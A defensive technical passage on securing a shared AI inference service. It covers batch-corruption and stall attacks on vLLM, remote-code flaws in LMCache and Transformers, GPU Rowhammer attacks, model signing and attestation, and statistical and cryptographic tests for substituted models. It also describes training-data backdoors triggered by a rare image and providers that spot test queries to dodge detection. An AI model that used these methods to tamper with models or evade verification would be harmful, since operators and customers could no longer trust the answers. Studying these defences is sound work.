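In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her mother. The model gave the correct total of 87 when it processed the problem alone. When it processed the problem alongside the trigger request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 every time, in fluent and confident prose. A similar error might leave one of three visitors out of the shop's summary, and the shop would have no sign that anything was wrong.

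The attacker could not choose which wrong answer a victim received. Zhao and colleagues tried three unrelated texts in the trigger request, and each affected victim received the same corrupted answer every time. The paper's opening pages describe one symptom as a value copied from another request, but the 63 comes entirely from the victim's own numbers. These results are therefore evidence of corrupted answers but not of data leaking between requests.

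The catalogue entry for this fault is CVE-2026-7141. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, marks it as disputed and reports that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It also quotes a third party who offers a harmless explanation, which is that vLLM groups requests that arrive together, and groups of different shapes may use different low-level routines that round numbers differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the entry as disputed on 28 October.

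Rounding could still produce the same wrong answer every time if the trigger request made vLLM group the work differently, whatever text the trigger contained. GRIEF's replay check is better evidence against rounding, because rounding should change only tokens that were nearly tied. The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which makes results independent of how the server groups requests. If the answers still changed, rounding could not be the cause.

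A problem on Groq's live service has fewer alternative explanations. In the forum thread *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer reported correct answers with up to four simultaneous users, but strange tokens and broken formatting with more. Someone apparently from Groq replied that prefix caching was the cause and reported a fix. The thread doesn't show whether any customer's text reached another customer.

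The example service's separation claim is that no tenant's results depend on another tenant's actions. If rounding changes with the other requests in a batch, that claim is false as written, even though the cause is harmless. The operator can use the batch-invariant setting, which is likely to reduce speed, or amend the claim to allow for rounding. The amended claim needs a different test, which checks that the same clips get equally accurate answers on a quiet server and a busy one.

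Testers can look for corruption by sending clips with known contents from account B while account A sends GRIEF-style traces that include pictures. They should check B's answers for mistakes as well as for A's words, because a search for A's words alone would have missed the 63.

### One client that stalled all the others

GRIEF also found that one customer could make a shared vLLM server almost useless to everyone else. Zhao and colleagues ran eight ordinary clients against Qwen2.5-0.5B on an H100, a powerful GPU, and measured the time to the first token. They then added a ninth client that repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, waiting for each to finish before sending the next.

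| Period | Ordinary requests that got a first token | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

The median rose about 1,550-fold, which understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that got a first token. After those, the ordinary clients received nothing until the interference stopped. The server didn't crash or report an error.

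The unusual request added CPU work at every step of the model. vLLM's main loop, which starts each step for all requests, repeatedly had to wait for CPU time, leaving the GPU idle. Fair queueing doesn't help because the scheduler can't share out turns while the loop that runs it has stopped. This problem differs from short jobs waiting behind a long one, and from a picture that prolongs the model's answer.

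The example service's request limit would not stop the attack, and neither would a limit of four jobs in progress, since the client never had more than one. A budget for accelerator time might also miss it, because the accelerator did so little work.

The small model probably makes the result look worse than it would elsewhere. With half a billion parameters, it needs very little GPU time per step, so the extra processor work is a large share of the total. The same work might cause a smaller relative delay with a much larger model. But the server came close to a complete stop while it was far from overloaded, so operators should repeat the measurement with their own model instead of assuming that its size protects them.

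The request used only documented options, so an operator can reduce the risk by controlling which options reach the server. A customer of the example service sends a video and perhaps a question and doesn't need to set the model's technical options, so the front end can build the request itself and discard everything else the customer sends. A general-purpose service can't be so strict, but it can limit the range of each option and test combinations of extreme values.

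The operator should also monitor the time between model steps. If requests are waiting while the accelerator is idle, an alarm should go off within seconds, and the server can cancel running requests one at a time until the steps resume. This will sometimes cancel a job from a customer who did nothing wrong, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for ending a 47-minute stall.

### A cache server without a login

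The attacks above all use valid requests, but the programs that manage a cache can also have ordinary security flaws. In October 2026, one such flaw in LMCache, CVE-2026-105192, allowed attackers to run code remotely without logging in.

LMCache can run as a separate server that other processes contact over a network. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialisation in this mode. Deserialisation turns received bytes back into a program's objects, and in some data formats those bytes can include instructions that the receiving program will run. A format that can hold only plain data would have prevented this, and requiring a login would have kept strangers from sending such messages.

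The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that the flaw is exploitable when the cache server listens on an address that other machines can reach, and that no fix existed. However, OffSeq's entry of 16 October lists only versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6 as affected, which implies that 0.5.6 contains a fix. Version 0.5.6 is also above the range listed for the 16-bit fingerprint. Operators should install 0.5.6 or later and check LMCache's own release notes.

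A customer of the example service normally couldn't contact the cache server, but an attacker who had taken over a decoder on the same network could. The attacker would then gain control of a machine that stores prompts from every tenant. Separate cache keys wouldn't protect those prompts, because the keys only stop the server from matching one tenant's request to another's entry, and an attacker who runs code on the machine can read the entries directly.

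The cache server should therefore be on a network that only the inference servers can reach. When testers run their harmless program inside each type of worker, the program should also try to connect to the cache server, and every attempt should fail.

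## Checking that the deployed weights are the approved ones

All tenants share one set of weights, so a careful change to those weights could make every tenant's summaries omit something without causing an error message.

The service's integrity claim is that every answer comes from the approved weights running with the approved settings. Testers can split the part about weights into four smaller claims:

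- *Storage*: the model file in the operator's storage is the one that the operator approved.
- *Loading*: the inference server loads that file.
- *Memory*: the weights in the accelerator's memory stay as the server loaded them.
- *Routing*: customers' requests go to that model.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails:

| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Loading | The server starts from an old copy on its own disk |
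| Loading | Memory | An intruder calls a function that updates the weights while the server runs |
| Memory | Routing | At busy times, the router sends jobs to spare servers that still run last year's model |

The easiest claim to check is that the stored weights are the approved ones, but that doesn't help a customer whose video goes to a server running different weights.

### From a digest to a signed manifest

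SHA-256, a common way to compute a digest, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same digest. An operator can therefore check a 16 GB model by comparing its 32-byte digest with the approved model's.

A digest in the same folder as the weights gives little protection, because an attacker who replaces the weights can replace the digest too. A digital signature solves this because only the holder of the private key can produce one, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

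A model usually consists of several files. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends one signature for all of them:

1. The publisher computes a digest of every file, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The publisher lists the digests in a manifest and signs it.
3. The operator checks that the signature is valid and belongs to someone the operator trusts.
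4. The operator recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares each with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each manifest entry also gives the file's path, so swapping two files makes the check fail. The operator should reject any file the manifest doesn't list, because the loading program might pick it up automatically.

Computing a separate digest for each file saves time on large models. If one processor core can hash 1 GB a second, a 16 GB model takes 16 seconds to hash as a single file but 4 seconds as four equal files on four cores.

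The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking a model right after download and again just before loading it. If a server checks the file and loads it later, someone can replace it in between. The server can prevent this by copying the file to a place where no other program can write, then checking and loading that copy.

### Who signs models

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for these manifests and signatures. The format works with most kinds of signing key, including keys a company already manages.

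An attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by giving signers a short-lived certificate when they log in with an ordinary account. It also records each signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a program that signs and checks models this way.

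Adoption of model signing was still narrow in 2025. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, but describes the work there as a prototype. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. It found that Sigstore had eased the old problems of managing keys, but that difficulties with integration, privacy and company organisation still held it back. Privacy is an understandable concern when each signature goes into a public log.

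The publisher's signature stops matching as soon as an operator fine-tunes or compresses the model. The operator then has to sign the new version, which is useful anyway because this signature can record that the model passed its tests.

The operator can also sign a build record, which lists the process and inputs that produced a file. If the example service compresses models with a program that later turns out to damage some weights, the operator can use these records to find every model the program compressed. The OMS format did not yet include build records in mid-2025.

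### What a valid signature leaves out

Checking a signature detects only changes made after the model was signed. Suppose an attacker alters the training data so that the model never mentions a person wearing a certain badge. If the operator's test videos contain no such badge, the model passes its tests, the operator signs it, and every later signature check succeeds. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. Signing twice narrows down when a change happened, but only tests of the model's behaviour could find one made during training.

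An old model version also keeps its valid signature. If the operator replaced a model in June because it missed people in dark clothing, an attacker could restore it in July and it would still pass the signature check. Servers therefore need a list of currently approved digests as well as a trusted signer. The list needs its own signature and a version number that only goes up, or the attacker could restore an old list along with the old model. Operators sometimes need to roll back quickly when a new model fails, so the list can include one earlier version that is still safe to use.

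Changes to other files can alter the results even when the weights stay the same. An image classifier outputs a number, and a separate list turns it into a word. Swapping two lines of that list could make the service report every weapon as an umbrella. Preparation code that reverses the order of the colours in a picture would make the model less accurate, and a different prompt might too. The OMS format can cover any file in the model's folder, but label lists, prompts and preparation code are often stored elsewhere. The operator should sign them too, along with the options used to start the server. Every change to a prompt then needs a new approval, which will frustrate engineers who adjust prompts every day.

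### Model files that run code

Many older weight files use Python's pickle format. A crafted pickle file can run any command when it is loaded, through the same kind of unsafe deserialisation as the LMCache flaw. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. An operator can refuse pickle files and convert older models to safetensors in a sandbox before signing them.

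The server has to check the signature before it loads the weights file. If it loads the file first, any attacker's code in the file will already have run by the time the check fails, and may have disabled the alarm.

A model can carry an attack even when its weights are in a safe format. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in Transformers, a library that many people use to load models from Hugging Face. The attack was in the model's configuration file, which normally holds settings such as the number of layers. Transformers copied every setting from this file, including an internal one that could name an online source of faster GPU code. It then downloaded and ran that code, even when the user had told it not to run code from a model's publisher.

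Signing the model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the digest of a configuration file covers the name of the online source but not the code kept there, which its owner can change later. A model server without internet access would have been safe.

Pluto Security lists versions from 4.56.0 up to, but not including, 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but only on machines with the optional kernels package. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in six months. The kernels package had only 1.7 million downloads, which is probably a better guide to how many machines were exposed.

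The developers released a fix within ten days of the report, but the CVE entry did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. An operator who waited for the CVE entry before updating would have stayed vulnerable for those 81 days.

Another flaw in Transformers became public in June. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how the configuration file of LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures, could override the user's refusal to run outside code. PyTorch had a similar failure in 2025, when a crafted file could run code despite an option meant to load only weights. Operators should keep using these options but also load models in a process that has no internet access and only the passwords it needs.

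OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026), published on 30 November, reports a flaw in GPT-SoVITS, an open-source program that imitates voices. Its function for changing the model accepted unsafe files from anyone who could reach it, without a login. The entry gives a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, although it also rates the attack as complex and dependent on particular conditions. OffSeq knew of no real attacks. GitHub Security Lab had already reported unsafe loading in other parts of the program in 2025, so the developers had reason to check every place where it loads a model.

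If a transcription server had a function like this, a stranger could run code on the server or replace the model that transcribes everyone's recordings. Only the operator's deployment system should be able to reach such a function.

### Registries that anyone could write to

Software-container images often include a model, and operators keep these images in a registry. *Silent Sabotage*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, found 8,817 supposedly private registries on the internet that required no login. About 70 per cent (6,259) also seemed to let strangers upload files.

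Oliveira and Fiser judged this from the registries' responses, without uploading anything. They also cite an independent researcher who put harmless images into 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81 per cent), which suggests their estimate is about right. The figures seem to come from 2024, so the number of open registries may have changed a lot since.

The images contained 1,453 different models. Some belonged to companies that analyse city camera footage to recognise faces and detect traffic offences. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, which has no built-in signature. In a mock-up, Oliveira and Fiser took an image from an open registry, altered the model and put the image back. They don't report any real attacker doing this.

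An altered container image is dangerous only if a server accepts it. Many servers request an image by a tag, such as "production", and anyone who can write to the registry can move that tag to another image. A server that requests an image by its digest will reject any other image. The operator then has to enter a new digest for each release, which takes little work and gives a second person a chance to approve the change.

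### When bits change in memory

Checks on files can't detect a change made after loading. A single bit can be enough, because of the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

In half-precision floating point, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2^15, or 32,768. A single weight that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh all the others in its layer. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, which hardly matters.

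Trained weights are usually well below 2, so the top exponent bit is normally 0 and flipping it to 1 does the damage. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less fragile because one flip can change them by at most half their range.

An attacker can use a technique called Rowhammer to flip bits without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly rereading one row of memory can drain charge from the rows next to it.

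In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make a Rowhammer attack work on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and used four of these flips to attack five image-recognition models. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a model weight and reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The other two changed fraction bits and made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, although eight attempts were generally enough for one of the damaging flips.

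An accuracy of 0.1 per cent would at least be obvious, because users would complain within minutes if the service suddenly gave nonsensical descriptions of every video.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of the tables that decide which program can use which part of the GPU's memory. This let them read and change other programs' data. They then changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights stayed correct, so checking them in memory would not have revealed the attack.

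The usual defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, it can correct one flipped bit in a group of about 16 bytes and detect two, but it may miss three. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took about 6.5 per cent of the memory. Two cloud providers in the GPUBreach study left ECC off by default.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that ECC is no longer enough on these cards:

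| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | ECC corrects the flips |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | ECC corrects the flips |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | About one GPU crash an hour, and a way for an ordinary program to gain extra privileges |

On the same card, GPUThor caused about 7,200 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as the best earlier attack. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times is higher because it compares GPUThor's results on a more vulnerable card, the A5000, with GPUHammer's on the A6000. The attack also threatens availability, because each crash makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take 20 minutes on a cloud system.

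All three attacks need the attacker's own program on the same GPU, so a customer would first have to take over a worker there. The GPUHammer tests found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, though a stronger attack might cause some. For a service that runs on data-centre GPUs and keeps other programs off them, I would worry more about an exposed function for updating weights, like the one in vLLM that requires no key. Operators should still turn on ECC and watch its count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise could indicate an attack or a failing card.

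The operator can also check the weights while the server runs. Reading 16 GB at 2 TB a second takes 8 milliseconds. Computing a digest takes longer, but a check every ten minutes is still practical. The server often rearranges the weights as it loads them, in which case the digest of the weights in memory won't match the file's digest. The server therefore has to record a new digest immediately after a verified load and use that for later checks.

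### Attestation and confidential computing

An attacker who controls the server can make it report whatever digest the operator expects. Attestation gets around this by having the hardware produce the report:

1. As the machine starts, protected hardware records digests of the software it loads, such as the firmware, the operating system and the inference server.
2. A separate machine, the verifier, sends a new random number.
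3. The protected hardware signs the digests and the random number with a key that other software can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the digests. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
5. If everything matches, the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The verifier must be outside the machine it checks. It could belong to the operator or to a hospital that wants proof before sending any scans.

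A report of this kind may not cover the weights, because the server usually loads them after the machine has started. The approved software therefore has to check the weights' digests itself before using them. The report also describes only how the machine started, so its digests stay the same if an attacker later breaks into an approved program through a bug.

Operators often combine attestation with confidential computing, which keeps a machine's owner from reading or changing the memory of a virtual machine running on it. This helps services that rent accelerators in someone else's data centre. NVIDIA's version gives whole GPUs to one protected virtual machine. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar expect this to stop their attack, because no other customer's program would share the GPU's memory, but they didn't test it.

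Researchers have broken both protections, mostly with physical access to the machine. In December 2024, the BadRAM attack used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module report a false size, which let the researchers fake attestation on AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used a device costing less than $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a processor and its memory. The attack recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports.

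Attestation is still a strong defence against remote attackers, because they can't plug a device into the server. It is weaker against the owner of the data centre, who can plug one in. An operator who doesn't trust that owner at all should run the model somewhere else.

### Making sure requests reach the approved model

Suppose the example service has 40 model servers and an update failed on one of them. If the servers share the work equally, the old model handles 1,000 of the 40,000 jobs each day. A tester who checks five servers at random will miss the outdated one seven times out of eight, so the operator needs to check all 40.

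The service can also return output from the wrong model if it uses a backup provider when it is busy, or if it returns a stored summary that an earlier model wrote.

The router should send jobs only to servers that have recently proved which model they run. With attestation, each server can include the public key of its encrypted connection in the signed report. The router can then confirm that it is connected to the machine described in the report, because another machine could copy the report but would not have the matching private key. The service should also record the model's digest with every result, so that it can tell customers which summaries to distrust if it finds a bad server.

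This doesn't work for a model that the service buys from an outside provider, because the operator has no weights to check. The operator has to look for changes in the model's answers instead.

### Tests with a harmlessly altered model

Testers can try all of this on a staging system, a full copy of the service without customer data. They flip the lowest fraction bit of one weight, which changes the file's digest but should hardly affect the model's answers. They then put the altered file in storage, restart a server and time how long an alarm takes to reach a person.

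Other small changes test the rest of the chain:

| Claim | What the testers do | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Put back an old version with a valid signature | The server refuses it |
| Storage | Swap two lines of the label list | The server refuses to start |
| Storage | Add a harmless file that isn't in the manifest | The server refuses the model |
| Loading | Replace the file after the server checks it but before it loads | The server loads the copy it checked, or stops |
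| Memory | Flip the lowest bit of one weight in the running server | The next memory check raises an alarm |
| Routing | Connect a server that runs a different model | The router sends it no jobs |

The red team should also run the whole procedure with an unaltered model. If that sets off the alarm too, engineers will probably learn to ignore it.

The time it takes for the alarm to go off shows how many customers a real attack would affect. At 40,000 jobs a day, the service handles about 28 a minute. An alarm after ten minutes would leave about 280 doubtful results, and one after six hours would leave 10,000. If servers check the model only when they start and then run for weeks, a change to the copy in memory could go unnoticed for that long.

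Testers shouldn't try Rowhammer on the operator's cards. According to Lin, Qu and colleagues, these GPUs permanently retire a row of memory after an uncorrectable error, and nine such errors in one section are enough to classify the card as defective. Testers can instead confirm that ECC is on and send the monitoring system a false count of corrected errors to see whether anyone responds.

A final test checks staff permissions. With the operator's agreement, a tester uses an ordinary engineer's account to try to sign the altered model, add it to the approved list and restart the staging servers without anyone else's help. If one account can do all three, someone who steals its password can replace the model for every customer, and all the digests will still match.

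## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

An operator can check digests on its own servers, but its customers see only the answers. An operator that buys its model from an outside provider also sees only the answers.

Some providers substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested companies that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, such as compressing the weights further, skipping layers, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. A model can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from outputting their most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters.

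### Why the approved model can give different answers

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to its probability, so the same model can give the same video two differently worded summaries. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

Rounding differences, like those suspected in the disputed vLLM case, can also change which token is most likely. In the 16-bit format described earlier, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. The order of additions depends on the type of GPU, the software and the other requests in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt without random sampling, gave 80 different answers.

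Honest providers also use different number formats, temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, often without documenting them, so one unexpected answer doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model. One expected answer doesn't rule out tampering either, because a slightly altered model often chooses the same token as the original more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

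A statistical test accounts for this variation by comparing many answers with the approved model's normal output. The tester first sets how often the test may wrongly flag an honest provider, then measures how often it detects a real substitution.

Suppose the approved model describes 90 per cent of the shop's clips correctly. The shop submits 200 new clips with known contents and raises an alarm if the service gets 28 or more wrong. The approved model would average 20 errors and set off the alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If the provider switched entirely to a model that describes 80 per cent of clips correctly, the test would detect the change about 99 per cent of the time, but only 11 per cent of the time if the provider used that model for a tenth of requests.

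The shop could make the alarm more sensitive, but would then accuse honest providers more often. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, a shop that ran the test every day would wrongly suspect an honest provider about once every 25 days.

### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test that can detect a partial substitution from text alone. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it works only for open models:

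1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Use the local copy to calculate how improbable each answer is. A token's surprisal is −log of its probability, and an answer's score is (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.
3. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to as near zero as possible.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

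The third step works because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, and adjusting the temperature removes most of that shift. An answer from a different model often stays improbable at any temperature.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the local copy with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use. They chose a threshold that gave at most 5 per cent false alarms with any of them, which allowed between five and eight high-scoring answers out of 200. They then tested 26 real endpoints (separate providers' versions of two models) that appeared to be honest. To simulate cheating, they mixed answers from a substitute with answers from the advertised model. With a tenth of requests going to the substitute, they found:

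| Advertised model | Substitute | Answer length and settings | Detection rate, 200 queries | Detection rate, 400 queries | Highest false-alarm rate, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, same size | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | 0.33 | 0.62 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, same size | Up to 400 tokens, provider's defaults | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3% |
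| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | Up to 400 tokens, provider's defaults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.9% |

Longer answers contain more evidence. The previous Qwen release is harder to distinguish from the advertised model than the Gemma substitute is. In the first row, about 20 of the 200 answers came from the substitute, and the alarm went off only if at least eight answers scored above 3.

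More queries don't always improve detection. When the previous Qwen release came from its developer's own platform, the detection rate on long answers never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 queries and a quarter of requests substituted. The rate on short answers with fixed settings was 0.42 with 200 queries and a tenth of requests substituted, so the platform's default settings probably made detection harder.

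Each test cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. But customers of a media-analysis service usually can't use the test, because the service adds its own prompt. One provider openly added its own instructions, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79 per cent of short tests and 99 per cent of long ones. An operator that writes the whole prompt could use the test on an outside provider.

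### Re-running logged requests on a trusted copy

An operator that has the approved weights can check real answers after the event. It logs every request and answer, picks 1 per cent at random and re-runs them on a trusted copy of the model on a separate machine. If m answers came from an altered model, and the re-run exposes every altered answer it checks, the chance of catching at least one is

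1 − 0.99^m

The chance of detecting at least one altered answer is 0.63 if 100 answers are altered and 0.99 if 500 are. If re-running can detect only a fifth of altered answers, the chance with 500 falls to 0.63.

The comparison has to allow for rounding differences but still reject a different model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The trusted copy processes the request and the logged answer together, then computes which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed.

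One common sampling method divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. The seed determines a point on the line, and the token whose segment contains that point is selected. Suppose "car" occupies 0 to 0.620 and "van" occupies 0.620 to 0.950. A point at 0.619 selects "car", but if rounding moves the boundary to 0.618, the same point selects "van". That mismatch is harmless, but rounding is a poor explanation if the log instead contains a word whose segment is far from the point.

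vLLM uses another method, which adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the logged token's total falls below the total of the token the trusted copy would choose. The gap is zero when the two match. To set the tolerance, they measure these gaps on hardware and software that the operator considers acceptable, then look for batches of answers with unusually large average gaps.

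In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The tests could reliably detect weights compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, but usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache. For one model, accepting two types of GPU widened the tolerance so much that the average gap no longer revealed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Using the same hardware for the service and the trusted copy solved this.

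Fixed seeds also make cheating harder. Without them, a tester can only compare the average probability of the answers. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original model's.

The front end should keep the log, because an intruder on the model server could alter a log kept there. For video, the log must include the exact frames the model received, since decoding the file again may produce slightly different pixels. In the example service, each job's 32 frames take 19 MB at 448×448, or about 770 GB a day for 40,000 jobs. To save space, the service can keep the frames until it has logged the answer, then choose its 1 per cent sample and delete the rest. That leaves about 8 GB of footage a day, though some customers may not allow even that.

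### Recomputing part of the model in protected hardware

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, the full prompt or the seed, as Song points out, so they can't re-run anything themselves. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, a design that lets such customers check answers with the provider's help:

1. The provider publishes digests of the approved weights.
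2. The model runs on ordinary accelerators. The provider records the numbers that pass between groups of layers, called blocks, and gives the customer their digests.
3. Once the provider has committed to those digests, the customer chooses a block to check.
4. Protected hardware at the provider loads that block's weights and recorded input and checks their digests. It then recomputes the output and compares it with the recorded one, allowing for rounding.
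5. The customer learns only whether the check passed.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks link the customer's file to the final answer. The protected hardware holds only one block at a time, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in its memory.

With blocks of four layers, recording added 4 to 14 per cent to the time per request, and each check took 5 to 27 seconds. If the provider replaced the whole model, checking any one block would reveal it. If only one of eight blocks had changed, a single random check would have a one in eight chance of finding it, and the customer would need 23 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

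AFTUNE has two practical problems for video. Jin and colleagues found that one common 16-bit format produces rounding errors large enough to hide some malicious changes, so they recommend at least 32 bits for inference, which needs more memory and computation than many services currently use. Recording a video request also takes much more storage than the 1 to 5 MB they give as typical. If a model uses 5,120 four-byte numbers for each token, the example service's 8,256 frame tokens take 169 MB at every recorded boundary.

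### The current cost of cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for trusted hardware. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider commits to a model by publishing a short value that fixes its weights, then proves that each answer came from that model. A customer can check each proof without having the weights.

To make a proof, the provider turns the model's calculations into equations over whole numbers and shows that the intermediate results satisfy them. Random challenges make a false proof extremely unlikely to pass. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate result and because AI accelerators are designed for a different kind of arithmetic. One system the paper reviews took more than 13 minutes to prove a 2,048-token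 pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves a much larger model, takes 70 to 95 times as long (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

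If the example service used a model of the size Solberg tested, proving the frame tokens of all its jobs would take about 86 GPUs and cost over $5,000 a day. Proving a random 1 per cent would take about one GPU and cost about $50 a day, which a service with important customers could afford.

Sable's proofs cover the whole answer but could reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but, according to Solberg, checks only one token of an answer by default. Both systems' proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model, which the operator would have to serve to customers. In Solberg's text test, this version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at about 14 per cent of positions. The difference may matter little in practice, because two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and maths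 in whole-number form. The operator still has to test and approve the whole-number version.

Song proposes proving random parts of the normal computation instead, which avoids the need for a separate version. But with the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

### Compressed models, rare triggers and recognised tests

If the operator approves a 4-bit version of its model to save money, the trusted copy used for comparison has to be that version. Comparing outputs with those of the original 16-bit model would soon raise a false alarm.

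If a provider compresses the model without permission, API-TAIL may miss it. Mei and colleagues treated compressed weights as an honest setting, and their test flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights at most 1.3 per cent of the time on short answers. On long answers, the rate ranged from zero to 53 per cent, and some of these endpoints also had other unusual settings. AFTUNE and cryptographic proofs show more clearly whether the weights have changed because they refer to exact weights.

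A backdoor that responds only to a rare image is much harder to detect from the model's answers. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a model that never mentions people with a certain badge, the badge appears in one clip out of 100,000. A test of 200 ordinary clips has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. The example service would receive about 12 clips with the badge in a month, and re-running 1 per cent of that month's jobs would have an 11 per cent chance of checking at least one of them.

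AFTUNE can detect a changed weight in the chosen block even if the badge never appears, because the change alters the block's digest. Jin and colleagues also planted two kinds of backdoor in a language model, and recomputing the affected blocks showed large differences from the clean model. A proof tied to the approved weights would also rule out a later change. But none of these methods can find a backdoor that was already in the approved model, and neither can a signature check.

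A dishonest provider may also recognise test queries and send them to the approved model. A request with a strange picture and an unrelated question is easy to notice. *SIF* (2026), which studies queries for identifying vision-language models, includes instructions for an AI judge to look for mismatches between the picture, question and answer.

Suppose a provider uses a substitute model for a tenth of ordinary requests, but recognises half of the test queries and answers those with the model it claims to use. The substitution rate in the test then falls to 5 per cent. In the four API-TAIL settings, this would reduce the detection rates at 200 queries from 0.33 to 0.09, 0.69 to 0.19, 0.89 to 0.29 and 1.00 to 0.95.

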